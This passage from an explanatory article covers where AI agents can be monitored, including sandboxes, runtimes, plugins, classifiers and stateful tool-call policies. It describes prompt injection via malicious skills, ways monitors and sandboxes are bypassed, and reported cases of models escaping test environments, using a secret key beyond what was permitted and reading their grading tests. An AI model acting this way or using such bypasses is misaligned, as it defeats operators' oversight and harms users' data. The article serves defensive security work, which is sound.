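# Monitoring AI agents in the sandbox, the runtime, the plugins and the host

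## How an AI agent is built and where it can be observed

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, read and write files, use online services and send messages. The model only turns text into text. A program around it, called the agent runtime or harness, calls the model, stores the conversation and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, answer email and manage accounts, so an agent often has passwords, access keys and permission to change files.

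Many operators run some of the agent's tools in a sandbox to limit the damage from errors and attacks. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, with limited access to files, the network and processes. The runtime, its extensions and the other programs on the machine often stay outside the sandbox. Monitoring an agent means recording or checking what happens in these parts, and engineers disagree about which of them a monitor has to cover.

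### One request, from message to reply

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps. It is a useful example because its documentation states where each part runs and because many people use it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that OpenClaw passed 200,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. Suppose a user sends OpenClaw a message from a phone, asking it to add up the invoices in the user's project folder and email the total to the user's accountant.

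In agents that have a gateway, the message reaches it first. The gateway is the always-on process that holds the runtime, the message channels, the credentials and the plugins. It runs on the host, meaning the machine and operating system on which the runtime and the sandbox run. OpenClaw checks the sender against a list of approved contacts and then queues the message. *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes the next steps. Each conversation has only one run at a time. The runtime assembles a prompt from its base instructions, the agent's skills, standing files of background information and the earlier conversation, and sends it to the model, which usually runs on an outside provider's servers.

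The model's output can contain an answer, reasoning text (the chain of thought) and one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for an action that names a tool and gives its arguments. In this case, it might name the shell tool and give a command that reads the invoices and adds up the amounts. The call is only text and has no effect on any machine until the runtime acts on it.

The runtime checks the arguments against the format that the tool expects and then executes the call. In the version that Suwansathit and colleagues examined, the runtime handled file reads and web fetches inside its own process and forwarded other calls to the host for execution. If the operator has switched sandboxing on, shell commands and file edits run in a container instead. The gateway process and any tool that the operator has explicitly exempted still run outside the sandbox, according to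 OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. Sandboxing is off by default, and OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that a fresh installation runs commands directly on the gateway's machine without asking first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has a sandbox for its shell tool. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how the operating system enforces the limits on file and network access.

Such a sandbox is rarely fully isolated. OpenClaw's standard container has no network access and a read-only system disk, but the operator can give it write access to the agent's working folder, and any file that a sandboxed command creates there also appears on the host. Another sandbox type that OpenClaw supports copies the working folder back to the host after every command by default.

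The runtime then returns the tool's result to the model. In Anthropic's published agent toolkit, tool results arrive in the same type of message as the user's input, which helps explain why a model can mistake one for the other. Now that the model has the total, it outputs a second tool call to send the mail, and a mail plugin inside the gateway carries it out. The model then writes a short confirmation. The runtime delivers it and saves the transcript to disk, and the next message starts the loop again with the stored conversation as part of the prompt. By default, OpenClaw lets a single attempt at a request run for up to 48 hours.

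### What people add to an agent

The mail plugin is an extension, and extensions differ in where they run. A plugin is code that the runtime loads to gain tools, hooks or services. OpenClaw runs its plugins in-process, meaning inside the gateway's operating-system process and with that process's memory and permissions, and advises operators to treat them as trusted code. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* lists message channels, web search, background services and web routes among the things a plugin can register, and even the connections to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are plugins. For some compatible bundles, however, OpenClaw reads the description and never loads the code into its own process.

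A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent reads to learn a task. It has no process of its own. Its text enters the prompt, and any scripts the model calls run wherever the agent's shell commands run. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the runtime treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions. If someone edits a skill's instruction file during a conversation, OpenClaw can load the new version at the agent's next turn.

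An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. It runs in its own process, either on the host or on somebody else's machine. The runtime has the request it sent and the response it received, but no record of what the server did in between.

A hook is code that the runtime runs automatically at a set moment. OpenClaw runs hooks in-process before and after each tool call, before a message goes out, and before a new skill or plugin is installed. A hook is therefore a natural place to put a monitor, but it is also an addition that may itself need monitoring.

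### Jailbreaks, unsafe tool use and risky additions

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its rules. The text of the user's message and the model's response may be the only evidence, because a model can give out forbidden instructions in a chat reply without running a command or changing a file.

In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions in content it reads while working, such as a web page, an e-mail or a document, as if its user had given them. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. OpenClaw uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly, for any crafted message that manipulates the model, including a direct message from a stranger. Its guidance also warns that an assistant that accepts messages only from its owner is still at risk, because search results, attachments and pasted logs reach the model too.

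Jailbreaks and injections corrupt what the model reads, so the attacker need not run any code. Suwansathit and colleagues call this stage of an attack "Context Manipulation" and find no equivalent for it in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalog of intrusion tactics. The harmful actions then follow as ordinary tool calls. In their account, the runtime has no basis for telling these calls apart from the ones its operator intended. Some of the disagreement about monitoring is over whether this still holds when a monitor can read the prompt and the model's reasoning as well as the call.

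Unsafe tool use means actions that harm the user or somebody else, or that go beyond what the user authorized. A jailbreak, a prompt injection, a mistake by the model or a careless request can cause it. The evidence consists of the tool call and the processes, file accesses and network connections that result from it. This evidence is often ambiguous. For example, reading an access key is routine if the user has asked the agent to publish a website, but alarming if the user has asked it to add up invoices.

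Risky additions are plugins, skills, MCP servers or hooks that are malicious, badly written or more powerful than the operator realizes. They show up as changed components, such as a new folder, an altered file or a new tool. The change can precede any harm by weeks. Agents can also make such changes themselves. OpenClaw includes tools that let the agent alter the gateway's configuration and create scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends. OpenClaw recommends withholding these tools from any agent that handles untrusted content.

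A single attack can fall under all of these headings. For example, a malicious skill is a risky addition, and its only harmful part may be a paragraph of instructions. Those instructions lead to a tool call. The text, the action and the changed component then appear in different places, possibly on different days.

### Where a monitor can sit

A monitoring point is a place in the system where software records or checks events. Five of them matter for agents.

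| Monitoring point | Location | Events available there | Ways to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Inside the container or virtual machine, or at its edge | Processes, file accesses and connection attempts of the tools that run in it | Deny the operation or end the process |
| Runtime | In the program that calls the model | Messages, prompts, tool calls and results; the chain of thought where the provider returns it | Refuse or change a tool call, hold back a message |
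| Host | In the operating system, or in a security program that runs on it | Processes, file accesses and connections of programs across the machine | Deny the operation or end the process |
| Network boundary | A proxy or firewall between the sandbox or the machine and the outside | Destinations, times and volumes; content where the proxy can decrypt it | Refuse or cut the connection |
| Store of installed additions | The folders and configuration files that hold plugins, skills and server entries | New or changed files, versions, publishers | Refuse or undo the installation |

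The table lists what can be collected at each point, which is more than most products collect. For example, OpenClaw's gateway keeps an audit ledger of runs and tool calls, but the ledger holds only metadata and leaves out prompts, messages, tool arguments and tool results. Anyone who wants to know what a command contained has to read the transcript.

### Recording an event and stopping it

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes observation events, which report activity without delaying it, from decision events, where the software holds an operation until the monitor gives its verdict. OpenClaw has both. A hook that runs before a tool call can block the call, and no other hook can then lift the block, while the audit ledger only records activity. An event reported in advance is not necessarily a decision event. In Ferrando's system, a monitor can be notified of a request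 before it goes out and still be unable to stop it, because the operator has set that connection to observation only.

Monitors also need to treat attempts and effects separately. If a monitor blocks the deletion of a file, the audit record should include the attempt even though the file still exists. But if the monitor treats the blocked attempt as a permanent violation, it may reject every harmless request that follows. Ferrando therefore distinguishes a gate, which evaluates the current request based on what has actually happened, from an audit monitor, which keeps the full history of attempts.

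Under what conditions does a gate keep out every harmful effect? Ferrando proves that four are sufficient:

- Every effect passes through a point where the gate can hold it.
- Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so that the gate judges the actual state of the system and not an outdated one.
- The gate rejects every impermissible request before its release.
- A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, really does keep the operation from going ahead.

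The proof is a short induction. At the start no operations have run, so none has caused harm. A blocked request never runs, and a released one has passed the check, so this remains true after every step. The conditions are hard to meet in practice. The first fails if even one tool can reach the outside by an unchecked route, and the last fails if the monitor lets operations through whenever it runs out of time.

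A gate also needs enough information to judge by. Write τ for a history of events, obs(τ) for the part of that history that reaches the monitor, and b(τ) for the correct answer to the monitor's question, say, whether a pending mail is permissible. Ferrando requires that for any two possible histories τ and τ′:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⟹ b(τ) = b(τ′)

A monitor can enforce a rule only if any two histories that look the same to it call for the same answer. Suppose the rule allows mail to the accountant but not to strangers, and the monitor can see only that a mail is waiting. No improvement in its analysis can then distinguish a mail to the accountant from a mail to a stranger, so it must either block both, including the legitimate one, or allow both. For the same reason, OpenClaw's audit ledger alone cannot answer any question that depends on the arguments of a tool call.

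### The reference monitor

Computer security has an older and stricter standard for a gate of this sort. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the findings of an expert panel to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried less about outsiders than about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write programs and turn them against the system. It proposed a reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

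- The system always invokes it, without exceptions.
- It is tamper-proof.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The rule against exceptions matters a good deal for agents because Anderson counts any programs exempted from the check as part of the security apparatus, so they must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The panel applied this to a computer of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even while it was doing work on a user's behalf. The operating system could not qualify as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had already broken into it several times.

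The same three questions apply to an agent's monitor: whether every relevant action passes through it, whether the agent or any code added to the agent can alter it or switch it off, and whether anyone can establish that it works. Some popular designs will have trouble with the third question. For example, a second language model that reads the agent's transcripts may be accurate, but nobody can test it completely in Anderson's sense.

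The standard also has a limit for agents. A reference monitor checks whether an access is authorized, but an agent that follows a planted instruction will often use access that its owner deliberately granted. Anderson's requirements make the check dependable but don't supply the rule it enforces, which for an agent may depend on what the user asked for ten minutes earlier.

### An assistant and four events

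The four events below use the assistant with the invoices as a test case. It runs its shell commands in a sandbox. The operator has given the sandbox write access to the project folder, which is an ordinary folder on the host. A mail plugin runs in the gateway and holds the login for the user's mail account. This morning the assistant received a new skill for processing invoices that the user had found in a public registry.

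1. A message arrives that jailbreaks the model, and the model sets aside a rule that it would otherwise have kept.
2. A shell command in the sandbox reads a file in the project folder that contains an access key.
3. The mail plugin sends customer data to an outside address, either because the model called it or because the plugin's own code did so unprompted.
4. A command in the sandbox writes a file to the project folder. Nothing runs the file today. Tomorrow a scheduled program on the host, which is not part of the agent, will run it.

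These events may be steps in one attack, or they may be unrelated. The new skill may have caused the command, the mail and the file, or none of them. Most of these events could also be innocent. The user may have requested a job that needs the key, the outside address may belong to the user's accountant, and the file may correct a script that the user runs every night.

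## The case for monitoring the sandbox and its boundary

Two of the four events take place inside the sandbox. One is the shell command that reads the access key, and the other is the command that writes a file for a host program to run tomorrow. One school of agent security focuses its monitoring on events like these. An agent's actions harm a computer or its data only when some program opens a file, starts another program or makes a connection. If all of that has to happen inside a sandbox with few exits, an operator can monitor the sandbox and its exits without understanding much about the model.

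The main reason to monitor the sandbox and its boundary is that the evidence does not depend on the agent's own account. Agents usually keep a log of their reasoning, tool calls and results, known as a trajectory. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) points out that the smallest unit in this log is a single action. In its example, an attacker has added a script to a skill for checking citations. The script uploads the user's private keys and then performs the check that the user expected. The trajectory shows one successful tool call, but the operating system's record shows the key file being opened and a connection to an unknown host.

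Limits set in the operating system are also harder to get around than checks on tool calls. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* draws on the experience of the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It explains that software that checks tool calls can stop a command before it starts, but can't control the processes that the command launches. Attackers use this gap to reach a forbidden tool through an approved one. Operating system limits apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. The programmer Willison (2026) distrusts lists of "safe" commands for the same reason. He would rather assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and restrict the process.

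Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage one failure could do keeps growing as agents get more access. A boundary caps that damage whether an attacker, a careless user or the model causes it.

### What a sandbox monitor records

To open a file or a connection, a program has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Most of a sandbox monitor's evidence is a log of these calls, with the process that made each one, the file or address it named, the time and the result. For the invoice job, the log might show a shell starting Python, Python opening twelve invoices and a settings file, and then a connection that the sandbox blocked. The blocked connection is probably the most useful entry, since adding up invoices doesn't require one.

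The quality of the record depends on how the operator builds the sandbox. A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel gives a private set of files, processes and network connections. It shares the host's kernel, so a recorder on the host can log its system calls by name, but a flaw in that kernel also exposes the host.

A system-call filter lists the system calls a process may make. The kernel checks each call against the list and can log the ones it refuses. On Linux, such a filter cannot read the file path in a request, so operators combine it with separate rules for files. Anthropic's web assistant uses gVisor, which handles system calls in a separate program and passes few to the real kernel.

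A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which isolates it better from the host but makes it harder to monitor from there. An operator watching from the host can see disk operations and network packets, but not named files and processes. The operator therefore has to put a recorder inside the virtual machine or reconstruct its activity by inspecting its memory from outside.

A proxy at the network exit relays connections to destinations on an allowlist, refuses the rest and logs both. The proxy can also keep access keys out of the sandbox. In a hosted sandbox from Deno that Willison describes, the code inside has only a placeholder for each key, and the proxy substitutes the real key when a request goes to the approved service. Code that steals the placeholder gains nothing, and the operator can log every use of the real key at the proxy.

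*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as having mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and capturing evidence, so an environment that yields no evidence does not qualify. The paper also proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim is only as strong as the weakest evidence it requires. For example, a perfect log of file accesses cannot support the claim that no data left the machine if nobody recorded network traffic.

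### The whole agent inside the box

In the invoice example, only the shell commands run in the sandbox, so a monitor there has no record of what the mail plugin does in the gateway. Supporters of sandbox monitoring respond by proposing to run the runtime, its plugins and its hooks inside the sandbox too. The plugin's mail would then go through an outbound connection that the proxy can log or refuse, whether the model called the plugin or the plugin's own code acted unprompted.

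NVIDIA's NemoClaw software runs the OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox called OpenShell for as long as the agent operates. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026) lists the controls. The agent can write to two directories and has read-only access to other system paths. OpenShell checks each outbound connection against a policy, blocks destinations the policy doesn't list, and presents them to the operator for approval. OpenShell's gateway forwards requests for the model to the provider the operator has configured. The operator can follow network activity and a live log in a terminal.

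NVIDIA describes this as control over every agent action, which overstates what the listed controls do. They cover files, connections and the routing of model requests, but none addresses an agent deleting a client's messages through an approved mail service. NVIDIA's list also includes no test results. Blaze Media's *Trump said the robot apocalypse is a 'hoax.'* (2026) reports that OpenShell is now part of NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform and that Anthropic and SpaceXAI have signed on to use it. Adoption by large companies is weak evidence that OpenShell catches attacks. The article also presents OpenShell as brand-new in October, although NVIDIA had documented it in April.

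Some developers prefer the opposite layout, in which the agent stays outside the sandbox and only the code it submits runs inside. Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released sandboxes of this kind in November 2026. This layout protects the runtime and its credentials from that code but leaves the runtime unconfined.

### What AgentSpy measured

AgentSpy, the framework from Bühler and colleagues, has had more testing than NVIDIA has reported for OpenShell. For each task, it starts a small virtual machine from an unchanged disk image, installs what the task needs, turns on the recorders and runs the agent. It then shuts the machine down and copies the logs to the host. The recorders log the system calls of the agent and of every process it starts. In the security tests, the recorders use eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs in the kernel. They run in the same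 virtual machine as the agent, so they are independent of the agent only while it lacks administrator rights there.

AgentSpy raises an alert when a process does any of the following:

- reads passwords or other secrets
- changes or deletes files outside the working folder
- runs programs from untrusted locations or gains extra privileges
- contacts a host that is not on the task's allowlist

Each rule tests a single system call, so the check doesn't need a second language model and always gives the same result for the same log.

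Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five attacks from Skill-Inject, a collection of ordinary tasks paired with malicious skills. They ran each attack five times, then ran the same tasks five times without the malicious instruction. The agent, OpenAI's Codex with an older model, carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18 and raised no alert in the other 32 runs.

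AgentSpy caught every completed case of data theft, destruction, denial of service and malware, but missed all four completed backdoors. The backdoor script changed a project setting so that a later upload could go to the attacker. Writes to the working folder are allowed, and nothing crossed the boundary during the run. The file that the invoice assistant leaves for tomorrow's program would look equally harmless. These differences between categories are more informative than the overall detection rate of 78%, which mostly reflects how often the agent carried out each of the five attacks, since there was only one per category. The researchers also disabled Codex's plugins, so the evaluation did not test how well the method handles a malicious plugin, even though the design would place it inside the sandbox.

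The same logs can establish what an agent normally does. AgentSpy reduces each run to the commands it executed, the files it used and the hosts it contacted. For two runs a and b, it compares each of these types of resource with the formula

sim(a, b) = Σᵣ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σᵣ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r))

where pₐ(r) is the share of run a's activity that went to resource r. Suppose all of Monday's connections go to one host, while on Tuesday half go to that host and half to a new one. The similarity is then 0.5 divided by 1.5, or one third, and the new host is what pulls it down. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. Three runs of one task were more alike than a set that included runs of a different task in 92.2% of comparisons.

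Two of the researchers then read the reports for 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. In 16 of them, the agent had done something unrelated to the task in at least one run. Most often it contacted a service that the task did not call for, and in six cases it read the tests used to grade it. An operator who checked only the final output would have missed all of this. The researchers could tell from the system log what had happened but sometimes not why, and when the purpose of an activity was unclear, they went back to the trajectory.

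Monitoring also seems to add little to an agent's running time. In twelve comparisons, each of ten runs with the recorders and ten without, Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the agent took. This rules out a large slowdown, but agents' running times vary too much for a test of this size to detect a small one.

### Controls that make the boundary worth watching

A log of the exits is useful only if the exits are few. NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers three controls mandatory:

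- Block network connections except to approved destinations.
- Block writes to files outside the working folder.
- Block writes to the agent's configuration files and extensions wherever they are, including inside the working folder.

The rule on configuration files blocks a way out of the sandbox. Hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit the files defining them can get code executed on the host. The Red Team would not let the agent make such edits even with the user's approval, so the user has to change these files by hand.

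NVIDIA also recommends controls that it does not count as essential. It advises operators to block reads outside the working folder, give the sandbox its own kernel, and supply secrets without exposing them to the agent. They should clear out old code and secrets before they accumulate, and ask the user again each time an action would breach the isolation. They should also sandbox the entire development environment, including its hooks, skills and MCP startup scripts.

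Much of this guidance exists because people who have to approve every action soon tire and approve without reading. The Red Team recommends setting some prohibitions that no user can override, letting the agent freely use the working folder except for configuration files, and making specific exceptions for known needs. It recommends refusing everything else by default, with approval case by case. This also helps a monitor, because routine work generates no approval requests and unusual requests stand out.

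Strict enforcement limits the evidence a sandbox can collect. When a sandbox blocks the first forbidden step of an attack, the later steps never run, and the log holds one failed attempt with no sign of what would have followed. AgentSpy instead lets the attack finish inside a disposable machine. An operator could vet the new invoice skill in a permissive sandbox like this and use a strict one for daily work.

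### Scoring a sandbox

Products sold as sandboxes differ widely in what they enforce. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scheme for comparing them, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. The taxonomy, published in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over destructive or unauthorized actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 3 for how finely the operator can set it and a score from 0 to 4 for strength. The table gives the strength scale. Its last column, which is not part of the taxonomy, explains what each level means for a monitor.

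| Strength | Type of limit | Consequence for the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | No boundary at which to record |
| 1 | Cooperative: the confined program can ignore it | Covers only programs that complied |
| 2 | Enforced by software that the program cannot bypass from inside, but an operator could reconfigure | Reliable while that software is sound and its settings stay the same |
| 3 | Enforced by the kernel and irreversible once applied | Reliable for the operations the rule covers, while the kernel is sound |
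| 4 | Structural: the resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No direct use to record inside; any permitted use goes through an outside component |

Replacing cooperative limits with enforced ones matters most for monitoring. Many programs send their traffic through a proxy only because they are configured to, and a malicious program can ignore that setting. Its connections then don't appear in the proxy's log, so an empty log doesn't show that the program made none. A kernel rule that permits connections only through the proxy prevents this bypass. This is Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check, applied to an agent's network traffic.

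The taxonomy also states which layers have to hold against which threat. It counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2:

min(S_files, S_network, S_credentials) ≥ 2

A company can combine products and take the best score at each layer, but excellent network controls do not compensate for passwords the agent can reach. The published scores deserve some caution because the project inferred nearly all of them from documentation without testing the products. The logging score also depends on how hard records are to tamper with and does not account for how long they take to reach a person.

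### Bad sandboxes or a bad idea?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems. According to TechRadar's piece, the escapes reveal little about sandboxing, because many sandboxes are so poorly built that they are easy to escape. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same with suitable tools. He thinks the OpenAI case surprised people only because they assumed the company had better sandboxes. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, also considers OpenAI's network restrictions far too loose for capable agents, though he notes the company has not explained its choices.

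Anthropic's incidents fit this reading even better. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached real organizations. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, so there was no network barrier to break through.

Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that every successful escape in SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether agents can get out of containers, used a known misconfiguration or a publicly disclosed vulnerability. The 499 signatories of an open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, blame the 2026 breaches partly on failures of basic security practice and partly on the models' behavior. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές*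 (2026), they want organizations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default, and they ask for more research to make models' behavior predictable.

The argument can be tested only if people can tell good sandboxes from bad ones before something escapes, because anyone can call a sandbox badly built afterwards. So far, people often cannot tell beforehand. When Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's test environment on the seven layers, the public disclosures lacked most of the information needed. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, says in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that outsiders cannot fully verify either company's account.

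Newer evidence also suggests that careful configuration of ordinary products may not be enough. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which a model specialized in hacking repeatedly defeated a virtual machine. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much attackable software to hold such an agent. Mickens and two colleagues had already proposed a stricter design, called Guillotine. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes it as a containment chamber for powerful models, cut off from networks, enforced in hardware and equipped with fail-safes like those of a nuclear plant. Such a chamber would lose much of the low cost that made sandboxes appealing, and an assistant inside it could not send email.

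In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green mainly assesses other people's arguments in the dispute, but he also raises a danger that exists even when each sandbox is secure. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. He sees this as having the ingredients of a worm, an attack that copies itself from one agent to the next. A worm could spread in the same way among personal agents connected by email, chat and shared documents. Each step could use a route that the operator had approved, and the boundary log would show ordinary use of a permitted service.

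CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, draws a related distinction between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. It cites a gym-booking agent whose permissions limited which part of the service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. The invoice assistant has the same problem even with its gateway and plugins inside the sandbox. It needs the mail service, so the allowlist has to include that service, and a connection to it looks the same at the boundary whether the message is for the accountant or a stranger.

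## The case for monitoring prompts, reasoning and tool calls in the runtime

A monitor in the runtime can distinguish an email to the user's accountant from an email to a stranger. The runtime has the recipient's address, the text and the user's original request, so the monitor can compare them before the agent sends the message.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections strengthen the case for runtime monitoring, because both work through text that a sandbox monitor may never record. Of the systems the operator controls, only the runtime has the request, the content the agent read, the model's proposed action and, if the provider returns it, the model's reasoning in one place. The provider receives most of the same text and can run similar monitors.

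An example in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why the user's request matters. In a simulation of coding work inside the company, a user asked Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, to find out why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Nothing in the conversation gave it permission to take the key, and OpenAI's monitor flagged the run as serious. A log of files and connections would show a program reading settings and contacting Slack, which debugging might well require.

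### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. It is usually much smaller than the agent's main model. The runtime or the provider can apply one at several moments:

1. When the user's message arrives, the classifier scores it before the main model receives it.
2. When a tool returns a web page, an email or a file, the classifier scores the content before it enters the prompt.
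3. When the main model has written its answer, the classifier scores it before the user receives it.

The software compares each score with a threshold, then passes the text on, blocks it or sends it for closer review. The threshold is hard to set because attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 is a jailbreak and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it raises about 100 false alarms for every jailbreak it could catch.

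OpenAI says that classifiers make jailbreaks much more difficult in its products. The system card's jailbreak tests leave out these classifiers, so the results measure only the model's own resistance. That resistance has improved but is not complete. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 selected prompt injections. Anyone who can email an assistant can try repeatedly, and with 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

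A classifier that scores one text at a time will miss attacks in which no single text looks harmful. OpenAI found this in conversations about self-harm and violence, where a user's intent often becomes clear only over many messages, and it now combines warning signs across conversations. Running a filter on everything also takes time. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative called CausalArmor, which tests whether untrusted content has overridden the user's request and cleans up the prompt only when it has. They consider such defenses useful against common attacks but say none can guarantee that an agent follows a policy.

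### Checking each tool call against a rule

A check before each tool call can give a firmer guarantee, provided someone can write the policy as a rule. Many useful rules depend on what happened earlier, so the monitor has to keep a record, called a state. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe the check with two functions:

Δ: S × T → S

Π: S → {Allow, Block}

S is the set of possible states and T is the set of possible tool calls. When the agent proposes a call t in state s, the monitor holds the call and computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t). If Π(s′) is Allow, the runtime executes the call and s′ becomes the current state. If Π(s′) is Block, the runtime refuses the call, keeps the old state and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something else.

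Take the rule "no external message after a secret has been read". The state needs two entries, r and v, which both start at 0. Reading a secret sets r to 1. Sending an external message sets v to 1 if r is already 1, and otherwise changes nothing. All other calls leave the state alone. The policy Π allows any state in which v is 0. The invoice assistant might then make these calls:

| Proposed call | State (r, v) before | State that would follow | Decision |
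|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Allow |
| Email the total to the accountant | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Allow |
| Read the file with the access key | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Allow |
| Email a summary to an outside address | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Block |
| Write the summary to the project folder | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Allow |

The two emails could be identical, so a monitor can treat them differently only if it tracks the state instead of judging each call separately. The blocked email leaves the state at (1, 0), so the agent can carry on with other work.

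The rule is also crude, because once the agent has read the key, it can't email even the accountant, whether or not the message contains the key. An operator could let the user approve individual messages, but then the monitor needs reliable evidence of approval. Ferrando warns that the model's statement that the user approved an action doesn't count as evidence. The evidence must also identify the task, or the monitor may accept approval for one task as approval for another. Clearing the state after every refusal doesn't solve the problem either, because the monitor may still need the erased history.

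### Rules about uncertain facts

This rule assumes that the monitor can tell which files are secret. In practice, it may rely on a classifier that gives a file, say, a 45% chance of containing confidential data. The usual solution is a cutoff, such as treating anything above 50% as secret, but this discards information. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of two messages with a 45% and a 25% chance of referring to a confidential matter. The monitor treats both as harmless because they fall below the cutoff, but the chance that at least one refers to the matter is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70%.

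The researchers, most of whom work at Google, therefore keep the probabilities and calculate the risk of the whole sequence. In their main example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive and file B a 20% chance. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the calculation is:

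- The redacted version of A is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- The combined file is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the events may well be related. A redaction tool that misses a certain kind of personal data will miss it every time, so running it twice on the same file may not help. The researchers therefore look for the highest risk that is consistent with the individual probabilities. Redaction could fail precisely when A is sensitive, which gives min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. B could be sensitive only in other cases, which adds 0.2 and brings the total to 0.3. A monitor that blocks at 30% would stop the file under this calculation but release it if it assumed independence.

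Finding the exact worst case takes time that grows exponentially with the number of facts. The researchers instead use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer R_SDP is never below the exact worst-case risk R*:

R* ≤ R_SDP

If the approximation is below the operator's limit, so is the worst-case risk.

The tests covered 197 runs of shell commands and 377 runs of agents using other tools. A run counted as a violation if the exact calculation put its risk above the limit. With the limit at 20%, the new method blocked every violation among the shell commands, compared with 72% for simple cutoffs and 60% for a method that assumed independence. The new method could not miss a violation because its risk estimate is proven never to be too low. The more informative result is that, at every limit tested, at least 98.3% of the runs it blocked were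 violations. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

These results show that the approximation is accurate, but not that the method would catch real leaks. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and, for the shell commands, added the step that sends the file. They also assumed that an attacker cannot influence the classifier's mistakes, which is doubtful when the attacker writes the text being classified. In long tasks, the method's worst-case estimate can climb toward 100% as files are repeatedly combined, even if each is probably harmless, and the monitor would then block almost everything.

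### OpenAI's auto-review

Many judgments about tool calls depend too much on context to be written as rules. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can hand some of them to a second agent, in a mode called auto-review. OpenAI introduced this mode because people were evading the approval system, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Frequent approval requests led some users to switch the sandbox off. A sizable minority of users at OpenAI had told Codex to run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which permits almost anything.

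OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the steps:

1. Codex works in its sandbox, and nobody reviews what the sandbox already permits.
2. When Codex wants to do something beyond those limits, such as contact a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere, it submits a request. Some calls to MCP servers also require one.
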